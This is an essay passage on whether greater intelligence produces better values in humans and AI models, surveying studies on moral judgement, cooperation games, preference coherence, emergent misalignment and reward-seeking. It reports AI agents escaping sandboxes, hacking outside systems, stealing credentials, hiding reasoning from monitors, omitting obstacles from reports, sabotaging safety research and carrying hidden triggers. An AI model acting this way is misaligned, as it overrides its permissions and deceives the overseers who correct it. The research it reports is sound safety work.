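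Intelligence may change whom people care about more than how much they care. Ahlskog (2017) argues in *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* that concern for friends and family comes partly from emotional empathy, whereas concern for strangers may depend more on deliberately taking their perspective. In his model, a person who starts to care more about strangers will do less for those close to him unless he also becomes less selfish, because his time and money are limited. This could help explain why intelligence predicts giving to charity, while questionnaires about altruism give mixed results. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation. People would also disagree about whether such a change was a moral improvement. Someone who thinks a stranger's child matters as much as his own would welcome it, while others might object that his own children would get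 less.

Patience is another possible explanation. In an article for Evonomics, Jones argues that people with higher IQs tend to be more patient, so they focus more on the long-term rewards of cooperation than on the quick satisfaction of exploiting or punishing someone. A patient father may be less likely to hit his son in a moment of anger. If he already thought that hitting was wrong, patience improves his conduct by helping him live up to his values, but it doesn't change his final goals. Patience would also help a man who wanted revenge wait for the best opportunity.

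Some other explanations involve no moral improvement. Intelligent people usually earn more, so a $20 gift is a smaller share of their income. But allowing for income hardly changed the results in the Swedish data, which counts against this explanation. PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving* reports that education did explain part of the link, perhaps because schools teach civic duties. Elinder and Erixson also mention that generosity may be a way of showing off one's abilities. And if intelligent people have fewer criminal convictions, that may be because they are better at avoiding arrest.

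There is fairly good evidence that more intelligent people behave somewhat better in some ways, especially when doing so helps strangers or has long-term benefits. There is very little evidence that they are more honest or less inclined to manipulate others.

### What people expect of intelligent minds

Most people seem to expect intelligence to do more than this. In one of nine preregistered studies by Myers and Everett, participants rated either a man, Tom, or an AI, OmegaAI, before and after a sudden leap in intelligence. The leap raised ratings of moral competence equally for both, but it raised trust only in OmegaAI and raised ratings of moral motivation about twice as much for OmegaAI as for Tom.

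Myers and Everett think the opposite would be reasonable. Humans depend on cooperation, so there is some reason to expect an intelligent human to take morality seriously, and less reason to expect it of a machine. Myers and Everett suggest that people see human morality as natural and intuitive, and so don't expect it to need much intelligence, but assume a machine would have to work out morality by reasoning.

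The difference between Tom and OmegaAI may depend partly on how the researchers asked. In the final study, 365 people said directly how much the leap would change each trait, and they expected about the same increase in moral motivation for the man as for the AI. So there is stronger evidence that people expect intelligence to increase moral motivation than that they expect a larger increase in machines.

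People often assume that someone with one good quality has others too, which psychologists call the halo effect. Myers and Everett doubt that this fully explains their results. Participants expected intelligence to improve moral competence more than moral motivation, and a large increase in morality raised ratings of intelligence more than the reverse. A simple halo effect should have made these differences smaller. However, nearly all the participants were British and were judging imaginary agents, so people elsewhere, or people dealing with real machines, might judge differently.

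### Do human correlations apply to other minds?

Even a strong correlation in humans might be only weak evidence about AI. *Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, an online discussion of Jones's result, concludes that the result has no implications for AI or intelligent aliens, because they don't have human motivations. The argument is more plausible for AI than for aliens. Bostrom, in a passage that Hot Air reprinted in *You should be terrified of superintelligent machines* (2014), allows that members of an intelligent social species might share even our loyalty to the group and resentment of free riders.

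Still, human data seem to have some relevance to non-human minds such as AI. Humans are the most intelligent minds that anyone has been able to study for long, and if clever people had turned out to be much crueller than others, anyone worried about AI would surely have mentioned it. How much the data imply depends on why intelligent people behave better and whether the same explanation would apply to a non-human mind.

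If intelligent people cooperate because they see that it benefits them, the same should be true of any agent with long-term goals, including a paperclip maximiser. But the maximiser would stop cooperating once it no longer benefited, just as the advantage of the intelligent groups disappeared in the shorter games. If intelligence instead helps people act on sympathy they already have, it wouldn't make a mind without sympathy more moral. A commenter on the essay by Bentham's Bulldog makes this reply to Aaronson's argument about education. Ahlskog, who proposes making people more moral partly by improving their cognitive abilities, accepts a similar limit. He says his argument doesn't apply to psychopaths, because it assumes that people already have at least a little concern for others.

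The human results would be more relevant to an AI that worked like a human brain or had learned human concerns from human writing. But it could still be far more intelligent than anyone who has ever taken an intelligence test. The Swedish test grouped men on a scale from below 76 IQ points to above 126, and a trend within that range might not continue far beyond it, or could even reverse.

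## Do AI models behave better as they become more capable?

Companies sell AI models of many sizes and replace them every few months, so researchers can compare weaker models with stronger ones instead of guessing from human data. But a model may show moral competence by judging dilemmas sensibly and still act badly when carrying out a task. Its preferences may also be too unstable for researchers to reliably predict its choices in one case from its choices in another. Researchers therefore need to test judgement, conduct and the stability of preferences separately.

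### Moral judgement

The Moral Machine is an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about self-driving cars that can't avoid killing someone. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) gave up to 10,000 such dilemmas to 75 versions of language models, which ranged from 270 million to about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Takemoto estimated how much nine factors affected each model's choices, such as the victims' ages, whether they were people or pets, and whether they were crossing the road legally. He measured how far each model's preferences were from people's by the distance between its nine estimates and the human ones.

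Larger models were closer to people, and the distance followed a simple rule:

distance is proportional to (number of parameters)<sup>−0.10</sup>

Each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the distance from human preferences by 10<sup>−0.10</sup>, or about 0.79. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore still be about half as far from human preferences as one with a billion. Models that reasoned at length before answering also came closer, and reasoning helped small models most.

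This is good evidence that larger models reproduce typical human verdicts more accurately, but weaker evidence that their verdicts are better. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness, so if people would rather save an executive than a homeless man, a model scores higher by sharing that prejudice.

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that at almost every company, the larger and more capable models differed most from a representative sample of Americans in their moral judgments. Kirgis asked 21 models to rate how wrong 116 acts were, from 0 to 4. The acts included a girl laughing at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play, and an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more harshly than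 the Americans did, and disloyalty and disobedience more leniently.

These two results are compatible, since deciding whom a car should hit is very different from rating a disloyal joke, and the studies used different human samples. Kirgis also tested only two to six models from each company. But the results show why closeness to average opinion is a poor measure of moral progress, since many liberals would welcome the shift Kirgis found and many conservatives would regret it. Part of the shift may not be political. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies directly train their models to value.

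Good judgement should also withstand bad advice. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then told them that experts or most people favoured one answer. On factual questions, more capable models were much less likely to abandon a correct answer under misleading pressure (a correlation of −0.78). GPT-4o gave in 6% of the time, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 68% of the time. On moral questions, capability had almost no correlation with giving in (+0.03), and the same two models gave in 13% and 12% of the time. If sensitivity to evidence and to ethics developed together, as Railton suggests, capability should have helped with both.

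However, the models' first answers to the moral questions were right only 50% of the time (48.6% for GPT-4o), which is no better than guessing. A model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones can't distinguish good advice from bad either, so it would be surprising if capability had helped. Kim and Flanigan point out that models gave in more often on moral questions than on factual ones even when they were over 90% confident, but confidence means little if the confident answers are no better than guesses. The study may mainly show that its questions failed to draw out the models' moral knowledge. The models were also old by the standards of late 2026.

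A model needs very little capability to sound principled. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had another AI model grade the answers on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the first stage want to avoid punishment, those at the fourth mostly follow society's rules, and those at the sixth appeal to universal principles. About half of human adults are at the fourth stage and about a fifth are at the top two, but 86% of the models' answers were at the top two. Even a model with 8 billion parameters averaged stage 5.17. Larger models scored slightly higher, though they had little room to improve.

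Some models gave principled reasons for choices that fit a lower stage of moral reasoning. This mismatch was largest in medium-sized models and smallest in the largest reasoning models. Greater capability may therefore help a model match its choices to its stated principles, although both the choices and the principles were only statements about hypothetical cases.

### Cooperation in games

Games are a better test of conduct because the model has to choose between its own score and another player's. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the earlier example, in points instead of dollars.

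The models were similarly good at games of strategy and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round versions of the game.

A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, reasoning ability or generation. OpenAI's small models cooperated less with each generation, falling from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If capability had a strong effect of its own, cooperation should have moved in the same direction across generations at both companies.

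There is some evidence that larger models cooperate more than smaller ones from the same company. Anthropic's Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, compared with 69% to 71.5% for its four larger models. OpenAI's full-size GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Mini or Nano. Affonso suggests that larger models may be better able to represent the cooperative norms in their training data.

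Two very capable models behaved quite differently in the last round, which is the most revealing because the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, as a selfish player who understood the game would. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10% to 20% for people usually. Claude may place some value on cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso accepts that it might just not have worked out the advantage of defecting at the end.

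Two studies from 2025 tested whether reasoning makes models more selfish. Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* used a public goods game with four players. Suppose each player has $100 and can keep it or put it in a shared pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each ends up with $200. If one player keeps her $100 while the others contribute, she ends up with $250 and they get $150 each. A selfish player therefore keeps the money, although everyone does better if all contribute than if no one does.

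Li and Shirado compared models from four companies with their reasoning versions, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 single-round trials.

| Model and its reasoning version | Prisoner's dilemma, without reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, with reasoning | Public goods, without reasoning | Public goods, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
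| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet and extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning versions cooperated less in every case, but the drop was large for OpenAI's and Google's models and small for Anthropic's. Cooperating less also reduced what the groups earned. Over ten rounds of a repeated game, groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of GPT-4o's contributions. Proto and his colleagues found the reverse in people, where the more intelligent groups learned to cooperate and earned more. However, the models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 had less reason than the students in that study to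 expect to benefit from cooperating.

Since o1 and GPT-4o had different training, Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o itself reason in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps, which is better evidence that reasoning caused the change. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". It may have treated the game as a textbook problem about maximising its own winnings, so a model that keeps imaginary money may not be selfish in other tasks.

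Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran a longer game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and could join a group whose members could reward or punish each other. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o contributed 13.7, but the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini contributed only 9.2 and 5.4.

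A third reasoning model, o3-mini, fits the study's title less well. It contributed an average of 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high setting also produced more free riders than the other two, so behaviour there was very mixed despite the higher average. Together with the small change in Claude, this suggests that reasoning doesn't have a single effect on cooperation. One model's reasoning may focus on what it can gain by defecting, and another's on what the whole group would lose.

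### Conduct in simulated work

OpenAI's own tests are closer to the tasks people give AI. In July 2026, its agents broke out of a secure test, hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports similar incidents at Anthropic. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model would go beyond the targets it was allowed to attack when its task was difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model released in September, never did.

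According to OpenAI, Astra was also less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions in general. But it was better at hiding its reasoning from monitors, at least in tests where it was usually told to try. At the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", which means making AI reflect human values.

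A later release supports this warning. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific work. But according to OpenAI's safety report, both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and were more likely to leave out obstacles they knew about when they reported on their work. Such omissions can mislead the people relying on a model even if it does nothing forbidden.

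GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the safety report, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so unchanged scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground. This worry is reasonable, because a model that recognises a test could behave better in it than elsewhere. Recognising a test and working out what the testers want to see both take intelligence, so good scores from a very capable model are weaker evidence of good values than the same scores from a model too simple to notice the test. Still, signs that a model recognises tests don't show that it behaves worse outside them.

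### Stable preferences

Asking whether a model's values are good makes little sense if it has no stable values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have stable values by asking 23 of them to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Preferences are inconsistent if they form a circle, as when someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea.

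Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow. The largest models had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes. A model that chose at random would have them in a quarter of sets, since two of the eight possible patterns of choices are circular. Larger models also had clearer preferences and kept to them more when the researchers presented the same choice differently.

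Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, thought this test was too easy, because preferences that are consistent on a fixed list can become inconsistent when the options change slightly. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. In a made-up example, the versions might describe a clinic that cures increasingly serious illnesses. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it chose better versions at least as often as worse ones.

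Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models, the smallest passed 25% of the time, the middle one 54% and the largest only 41%. Letting them reason raised these figures to 58%, 74% and 59%, so the smallest model with reasoning was more coherent than the largest without it. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 80% with reasoning. But a model with just 3 billion parameters scored 58% without reasoning, about the same as the largest GPT-5.4 model with it, and reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 71%.

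The test is very strict. A model that chose the seven versions 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90% of the time would clearly be responding to how good each version is, but it would fail because of the small dip from 50% to 45%. Most of the models' results did follow a broadly rising pattern. So both studies could be right: large models rarely contradict themselves about a fixed list of outcomes, but even the best don't apply their preferences consistently to small differences. Ajayi and colleagues add that companies often train small models on the output of larger ones, which may make the small models unusually coherent and hide an effect of size.

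The models were most consistent about protecting life and species, and least consistent about religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training texts. People disagree deeply about religion, so a model trained on their writing may pick up parts of several incompatible views.

Even perfectly coherent preferences could be bad, as a paperclip maximiser's would be. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models valued AIs above humans, despite their developers' efforts to control what they say. If coherence does increase with capability, a model's values will influence its behaviour more predictably. That would be good if the values are good, but otherwise it would make the model more dangerous.

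### Separating capability from safety training

Most of these comparisons can't show whether a stronger model behaves better because it is more intelligent or because it had more safety training. After a model has learned from a huge amount of text, its developers train it to follow instructions. They also give it safety training, which teaches it to behave in ways they approve of, such as being honest and refusing to help with crimes. A company's strongest models usually get more safety training, partly because they could do more harm.

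GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the test about permitted targets. It was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI also had strong reason to train it not to do the same thing. Comparing the two models can't show whether capability or training made the difference. Safety training can also hide a harmful effect of capability if it improves a model's conduct as much as greater capability worsens it.

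Takemoto tried to control for improvements in training by using each model's release date, and found that the date made no difference after accounting for size. But 95% of the models came out within a two-year period, and two companies may train models released on the same day very differently. Nearly all the models had also received further training, because models without it often answer questions unreliably. Kirgis acknowledges that his study can't show which stage of training produced the differences he found.

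Some evidence suggests that training matters more than size. Affonso's finding about companies points this way, although companies also differ in the texts they use. Ajayi and colleagues also tested GLM-4.5 before and after further training. The earlier version passed their coherence test 10% of the time and the finished one 79.5%, a much larger gap than between any two sizes of GPT-5.4. This gap isn't due only to safety training, because the finished model had also learned to follow instructions and the researchers had to score the earlier version differently.

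To separate the two influences, a developer could train a small model and a large one on the same texts, then make two copies of each. One copy would learn only to follow instructions, and the other would also get safety training, identical for both sizes. None of these studies did this. Suppose the results were as follows, where the invented figures are the percentage of tests in which each model behaved well:

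| Model | Instructions only | With the same safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 60 |
| Large | 50 | 85 |

Without safety training, the large model scored 50%, the same as the small one. But the large model learned more from the same safety training, so intelligence would make good values more likely when developers tried to teach them. Someone who compared only the small model without safety training and the large one with it might credit the whole rise from 50% to 85% to intelligence. If the large model had instead scored 60% without safety training and 70% with it, size would have added 10 points with or without the training.

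That would be better evidence that capability itself improves conduct, but it wouldn't show that intelligence leads to good values regardless of what a mind learns from. Both models would have learned from human writing, and the larger one might just have absorbed more of the decency in it. The developer would have to repeat the experiment with worse texts or lessons to find out whether the larger model still behaved better or had only learned the bad behavior more thoroughly.

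## Can training give a capable AI model bad values?

Dung says that refuting the orthogonality thesis requires showing that a mind needs particular final goals to learn certain abilities. He thinks current AI research suggests the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers can train a system to excel at maximising almost any reward function, as long as the system earns rewards often enough to learn from them. For example, some systems that play video games have become very skilled at moving in circles to collect points forever, even though this isn't worth doing.

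Dung assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal, which is doubtful. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. If it had a goal at all, it wasn't the one its designers rewarded. So rewarding good behaviour may not give a system the goal of behaving well. The example doesn't support the view that ability requires good goals, though, since the agent still learned to run through the level.

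Dung points out a bigger gap in his argument. A superintelligence would be able to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems, and he leaves open whether many different reward functions could produce that ability. A reward for scoring points may be enough to train a system to master a video game but not to run a hospital. If only a few reward functions can produce broad ability, then broad ability does limit a system's goals. Language models are a better test of this than game-playing systems because they already have broad abilities and researchers can change their values and observe the effects.

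### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model advised a bored user to take random expired medications and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for bad behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was trained on. Most of the model's answers were still acceptable. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

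When Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the bad code mattered less than what it implied about whoever wrote it. A programmer who gives a customer unsafe code may well be dishonest in other ways, but a teacher who writes the same code for a class probably isn't.

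Researchers at OpenAI soon found the same effect with bad advice. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared in models without any safety training, so the loss of safety training can't fully explain it.

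Rewarding a reasoning model for bad advice had a similar effect. A reward is only a number, so it gives a model much less information than thousands of written examples. Wang and colleagues therefore suspected that the training had drawn on something already in the model. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training, using a tool that breaks this activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models made such answers less common.

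On this account, a language model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of people, and training on bad advice makes it act more like one of the nasty ones. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the reasoning of some models. In the model that had learned insecure code, further training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

### Bad character and general ability

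Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model that turns bad also becomes less capable. They trained one version of each of two open models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on answers in the style of a malicious character, and another version on incorrect advice without any particular character. They then gave the models MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering the sciences, social sciences and humanities.

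The malicious versions became much more harmful, but their exam scores hardly changed. The versions trained on incorrect advice scored lower in every group of subjects. This makes sense because practising wrong answers is likely to damage a model's knowledge, whereas a malicious character can use accurate knowledge, such as which drugs are dangerous.

This result is a problem for Railton's idea that removing a mind's sensitivity to ethics might seriously impair its intelligence. He could reply that the malicious models still understood ethics, but understanding ethics without being motivated to act on it would be only moral competence.

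Su and colleagues found almost no misalignment after training on incorrect advice, although they used data from Wang and colleagues, who had found a great deal of it. The model's size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Nadaf trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on bad advice and more than a quarter of its answers were misaligned. Differences in the advice or in how the researchers scored the answers are more likely explanations.

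The exam results also leave Dung's question partly open. The models had learned nearly everything they knew before anyone gave them a malicious character. So the study shows that a model can keep its broad knowledge when its values are changed to bad ones, but it doesn't show that a mind with bad values from the start could have acquired that knowledge. A multiple-choice exam also doesn't test whether a model can carry out a long, difficult project.

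In another experiment, Su and colleagues trained models to act maliciously only when the user's message contained a particular word or phrase. Without it, the models behaved almost normally. A capable model can therefore have a bad character that ordinary testing would miss.

### Do a model's values hang together?

These experiments support the orthogonality thesis for models about as capable as those tested. A little training can turn a well-behaved model into a malicious one that knows just as much. But *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that Yudkowsky and some others thought emergent misalignment might be very good news. They had feared that developers would have to teach a model each kind of good behaviour separately, and that it would behave badly in any area they missed. If learning to write bad code makes a model's behaviour worse in general, learning a few kinds of good behaviour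 might improve it just as broadly.

On this view, a model's values are connected, so developers can't change its honesty and kindness separately. Socrates makes a similar argument about people in the *Protagoras*, where he says that courage, justice and the other virtues are one. The two interpretations are compatible, because a model's values could all improve or deteriorate together while its intelligence stayed the same.

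Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested the hopeful interpretation by making realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness and similar traits a small part of a model's training. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports that the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks for problems such as deception and flattery. Training on health examples alone also made it less likely to cheat on tasks unrelated to health. Later attempts to make the model harmful had less effect than they otherwise would have. This is fairly good evidence that good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can spread from one kind of task to another.

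Nadaf looked for the connection inside a model. He had it read the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as dangerously reckless and once with the speaker described as careful. Because the answers didn't change, any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from how it represented the speaker. The differences were similar across four fields, including computer code. Their average overlap was 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with less than 0.001 for random patterns. Nadaf calls this shared pattern a persona subspace, meaning a small set of directions in which the model's internal activity can vary.

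He then blocked the persona subspace while training the model on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. Adding the persona pattern to the original model, without training it on bad advice, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. This is strong evidence that the subspace matters in this model. However, blocking it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The subspace may represent a general capacity to portray reckless people, which the model would also need in order to learn the bad advice.

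Nadaf also trained models on the insecure code and on the version presented as teaching material. Between 1.8% and 5.2% of the answers were misaligned after training on the insecure code, and between 4.5% and 8.0% after the teaching material. Betley and colleagues had found the opposite with GPT-4o. In Nadaf's experiment, the first step of training pushed the model slightly more towards misalignment on the insecure code than on the teaching material, but this difference didn't show up in its later answers. So the idea that a model responds to the intentions behind its training examples has less support in small models.

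Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that training on harmful data gives a model a general evil persona. They trained six models on various harmful datasets and tested them on 822 questions. Before the training, they measured how much each model's internal activity differed between reading a test question and reading the training questions. The greater the difference, the less malicious the model's answer was after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. Bad values did spread, but mainly to questions that the model already represented as similar to its training.

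Li and colleagues also looked for a single direction in the models' internal activity that made them misaligned. Training on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice produced similar directions, with a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model raised its share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing that model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

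These results conflict less with Nadaf's than they seem to. The directions for medical advice and insecure code could be unrelated and still lie in a shared persona subspace, just as north and east are at right angles but on the same map. When Nadaf compared models after bad training, he used ones trained on medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, which Li and colleagues also found to be closely related. His evidence that code belongs with them comes from a model that hadn't yet learned any bad code.

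Li and colleagues also argue against the persona account. They told models to act evil and found that, on average, the evil answers did not become milder as questions got further from the training data. They conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from adopting a persona. But in one of the four models, the answers did become milder, at almost the same rate as after bad training. A persona may also come out more in some situations than in others. We can reasonably call a man who cheats at cards a cheat, even though he is more likely to cheat at golf than to be cruel to his dog.

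A model's values therefore seem to be partly connected. Good or bad lessons spread well beyond their original subject, but most strongly to similar situations, so developers may be able to teach good values without covering every case. This doesn't make intelligence tend to produce good values, because bad lessons spread the same way.

### Does more training produce reward-seeking?

Companies now use a lot of reinforcement learning to make models better at coding and other difficult tasks. A program called a grader usually scores the results. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that follows their intentions. The two models behave differently when the grader makes a mistake or is no longer there.

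To detect the difference, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one test, the first copy learned that the grader cared about finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders cared about honesty, and the second copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognise that kind of prompt as a test. One model wrote that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

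They ran this test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The later version did so 87% and 9% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. If they had tested the models only with a grader the models believed rewarded honesty, the later version would have looked like an improvement.

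The models also became more likely to side with the grader across 14 coding tests, although the size of the change varied a lot. When the choice was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, their behaviour changed much less. The shift towards the grader may not happen in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

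Based on a toy model, *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that training on more kinds of task makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a model gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If they all involve the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has 1,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are split equally among 20 kinds of task, each such trick has only 50 chances, but working out what the grader rewards still has 1,000.

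However, sincerely trying to do what the developers want also works across many tasks, so variety alone doesn't explain why reward-seeking would win. Reward-seeking has an advantage when graders make mistakes, because a model that aims at the grader's approval can then score higher than one that does the job properly. Better graders would reduce this advantage, but they might also make the two kinds of model harder to tell apart during training. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues developed a mathematical framework to help test arguments like these. The framework describes in numbers how training pressures make a trait more common. They think developers need to identify the pressures that spread bad traits to deal with the root cause.

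In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied what happens when graders are easy to fool. They trained a large Claude model, which they call Hacker-Opus, in 80 environments where they knew cheating was possible. In later simulations, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked another organisation's systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked those systems even after describing them as real. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Because both versions came from the same starting point, comparing them is more informative than comparing two released models.

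Hacker-Opus is evidence against the strongest form of the claim that a model's values are coherent. It appeared to have good values in tests with no clear grader and no opportunity to earn a high reward by misbehaving. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to help by making clear that a grader would score the answer. An earlier Anthropic experiment found a broader effect. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people and tried to sabotage safety research.

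In that earlier experiment, telling the model during training that cheating was allowed greatly reduced its other bad behaviour, while strictly forbidding cheating made that behaviour worse. This is probably because a model that cheats with permission isn't learning to be a character that breaks rules. Betley and colleagues' results when they presented insecure code as teaching material fit this explanation. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* suggests that something similar may have limited the damage in Hacker-Opus, if the model saw fooling a grader as an acceptable way to get through its training.

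More training can therefore make a model both more capable and worse behaved. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found this on a smaller scale in four artificial test environments, where a model sometimes used a hidden shortcut more often while its ordinary performance stayed the same or improved. Greater capability may also worsen behavior directly. Højmark and colleagues expect models that better understand their own situation to discover reward-seeking more easily, even without extra reinforcement learning.

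Still, some of the most capable models now cheat very little, at least in tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which gave models 25 opportunities to cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1%, while models from several other companies cheated more than 10%. But a reward-seeking model would score just as low if it expected Gray Swan to penalise cheating, so it would be useful to repeat the test on copies that believe the grader rewards cheating.

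## Does a good act earn more credit when the agent had to struggle?

People often admire someone who has overcome a temptation, but they also admire someone who would never have felt it. For example, dictionaries list "fearless" as a synonym for "brave", yet Mark Twain wrote that it is no compliment to call a creature brave unless it is part coward. The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein said the bravest man he ever met was a patient whose doctor had accidentally killed another patient with an injection. The man agreed to have the next injection to restore the doctor's confidence, and he died of fright when he got it.

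The philosopher Roderick Long, in *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, collects such examples and finds two conceptions of virtue behind them. On the Overcoming conception, a person is virtuous only if they struggle against temptation. On the Unity conception, a virtuous person wants to do the right thing and has no contrary desires to overcome. The Overcoming conception fits the common belief that easy acts deserve little credit, while the Unity conception fits what people hope to be like, since few parents want their children to grow up constantly resisting the desire to steal.

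### Kant on duty and inclination

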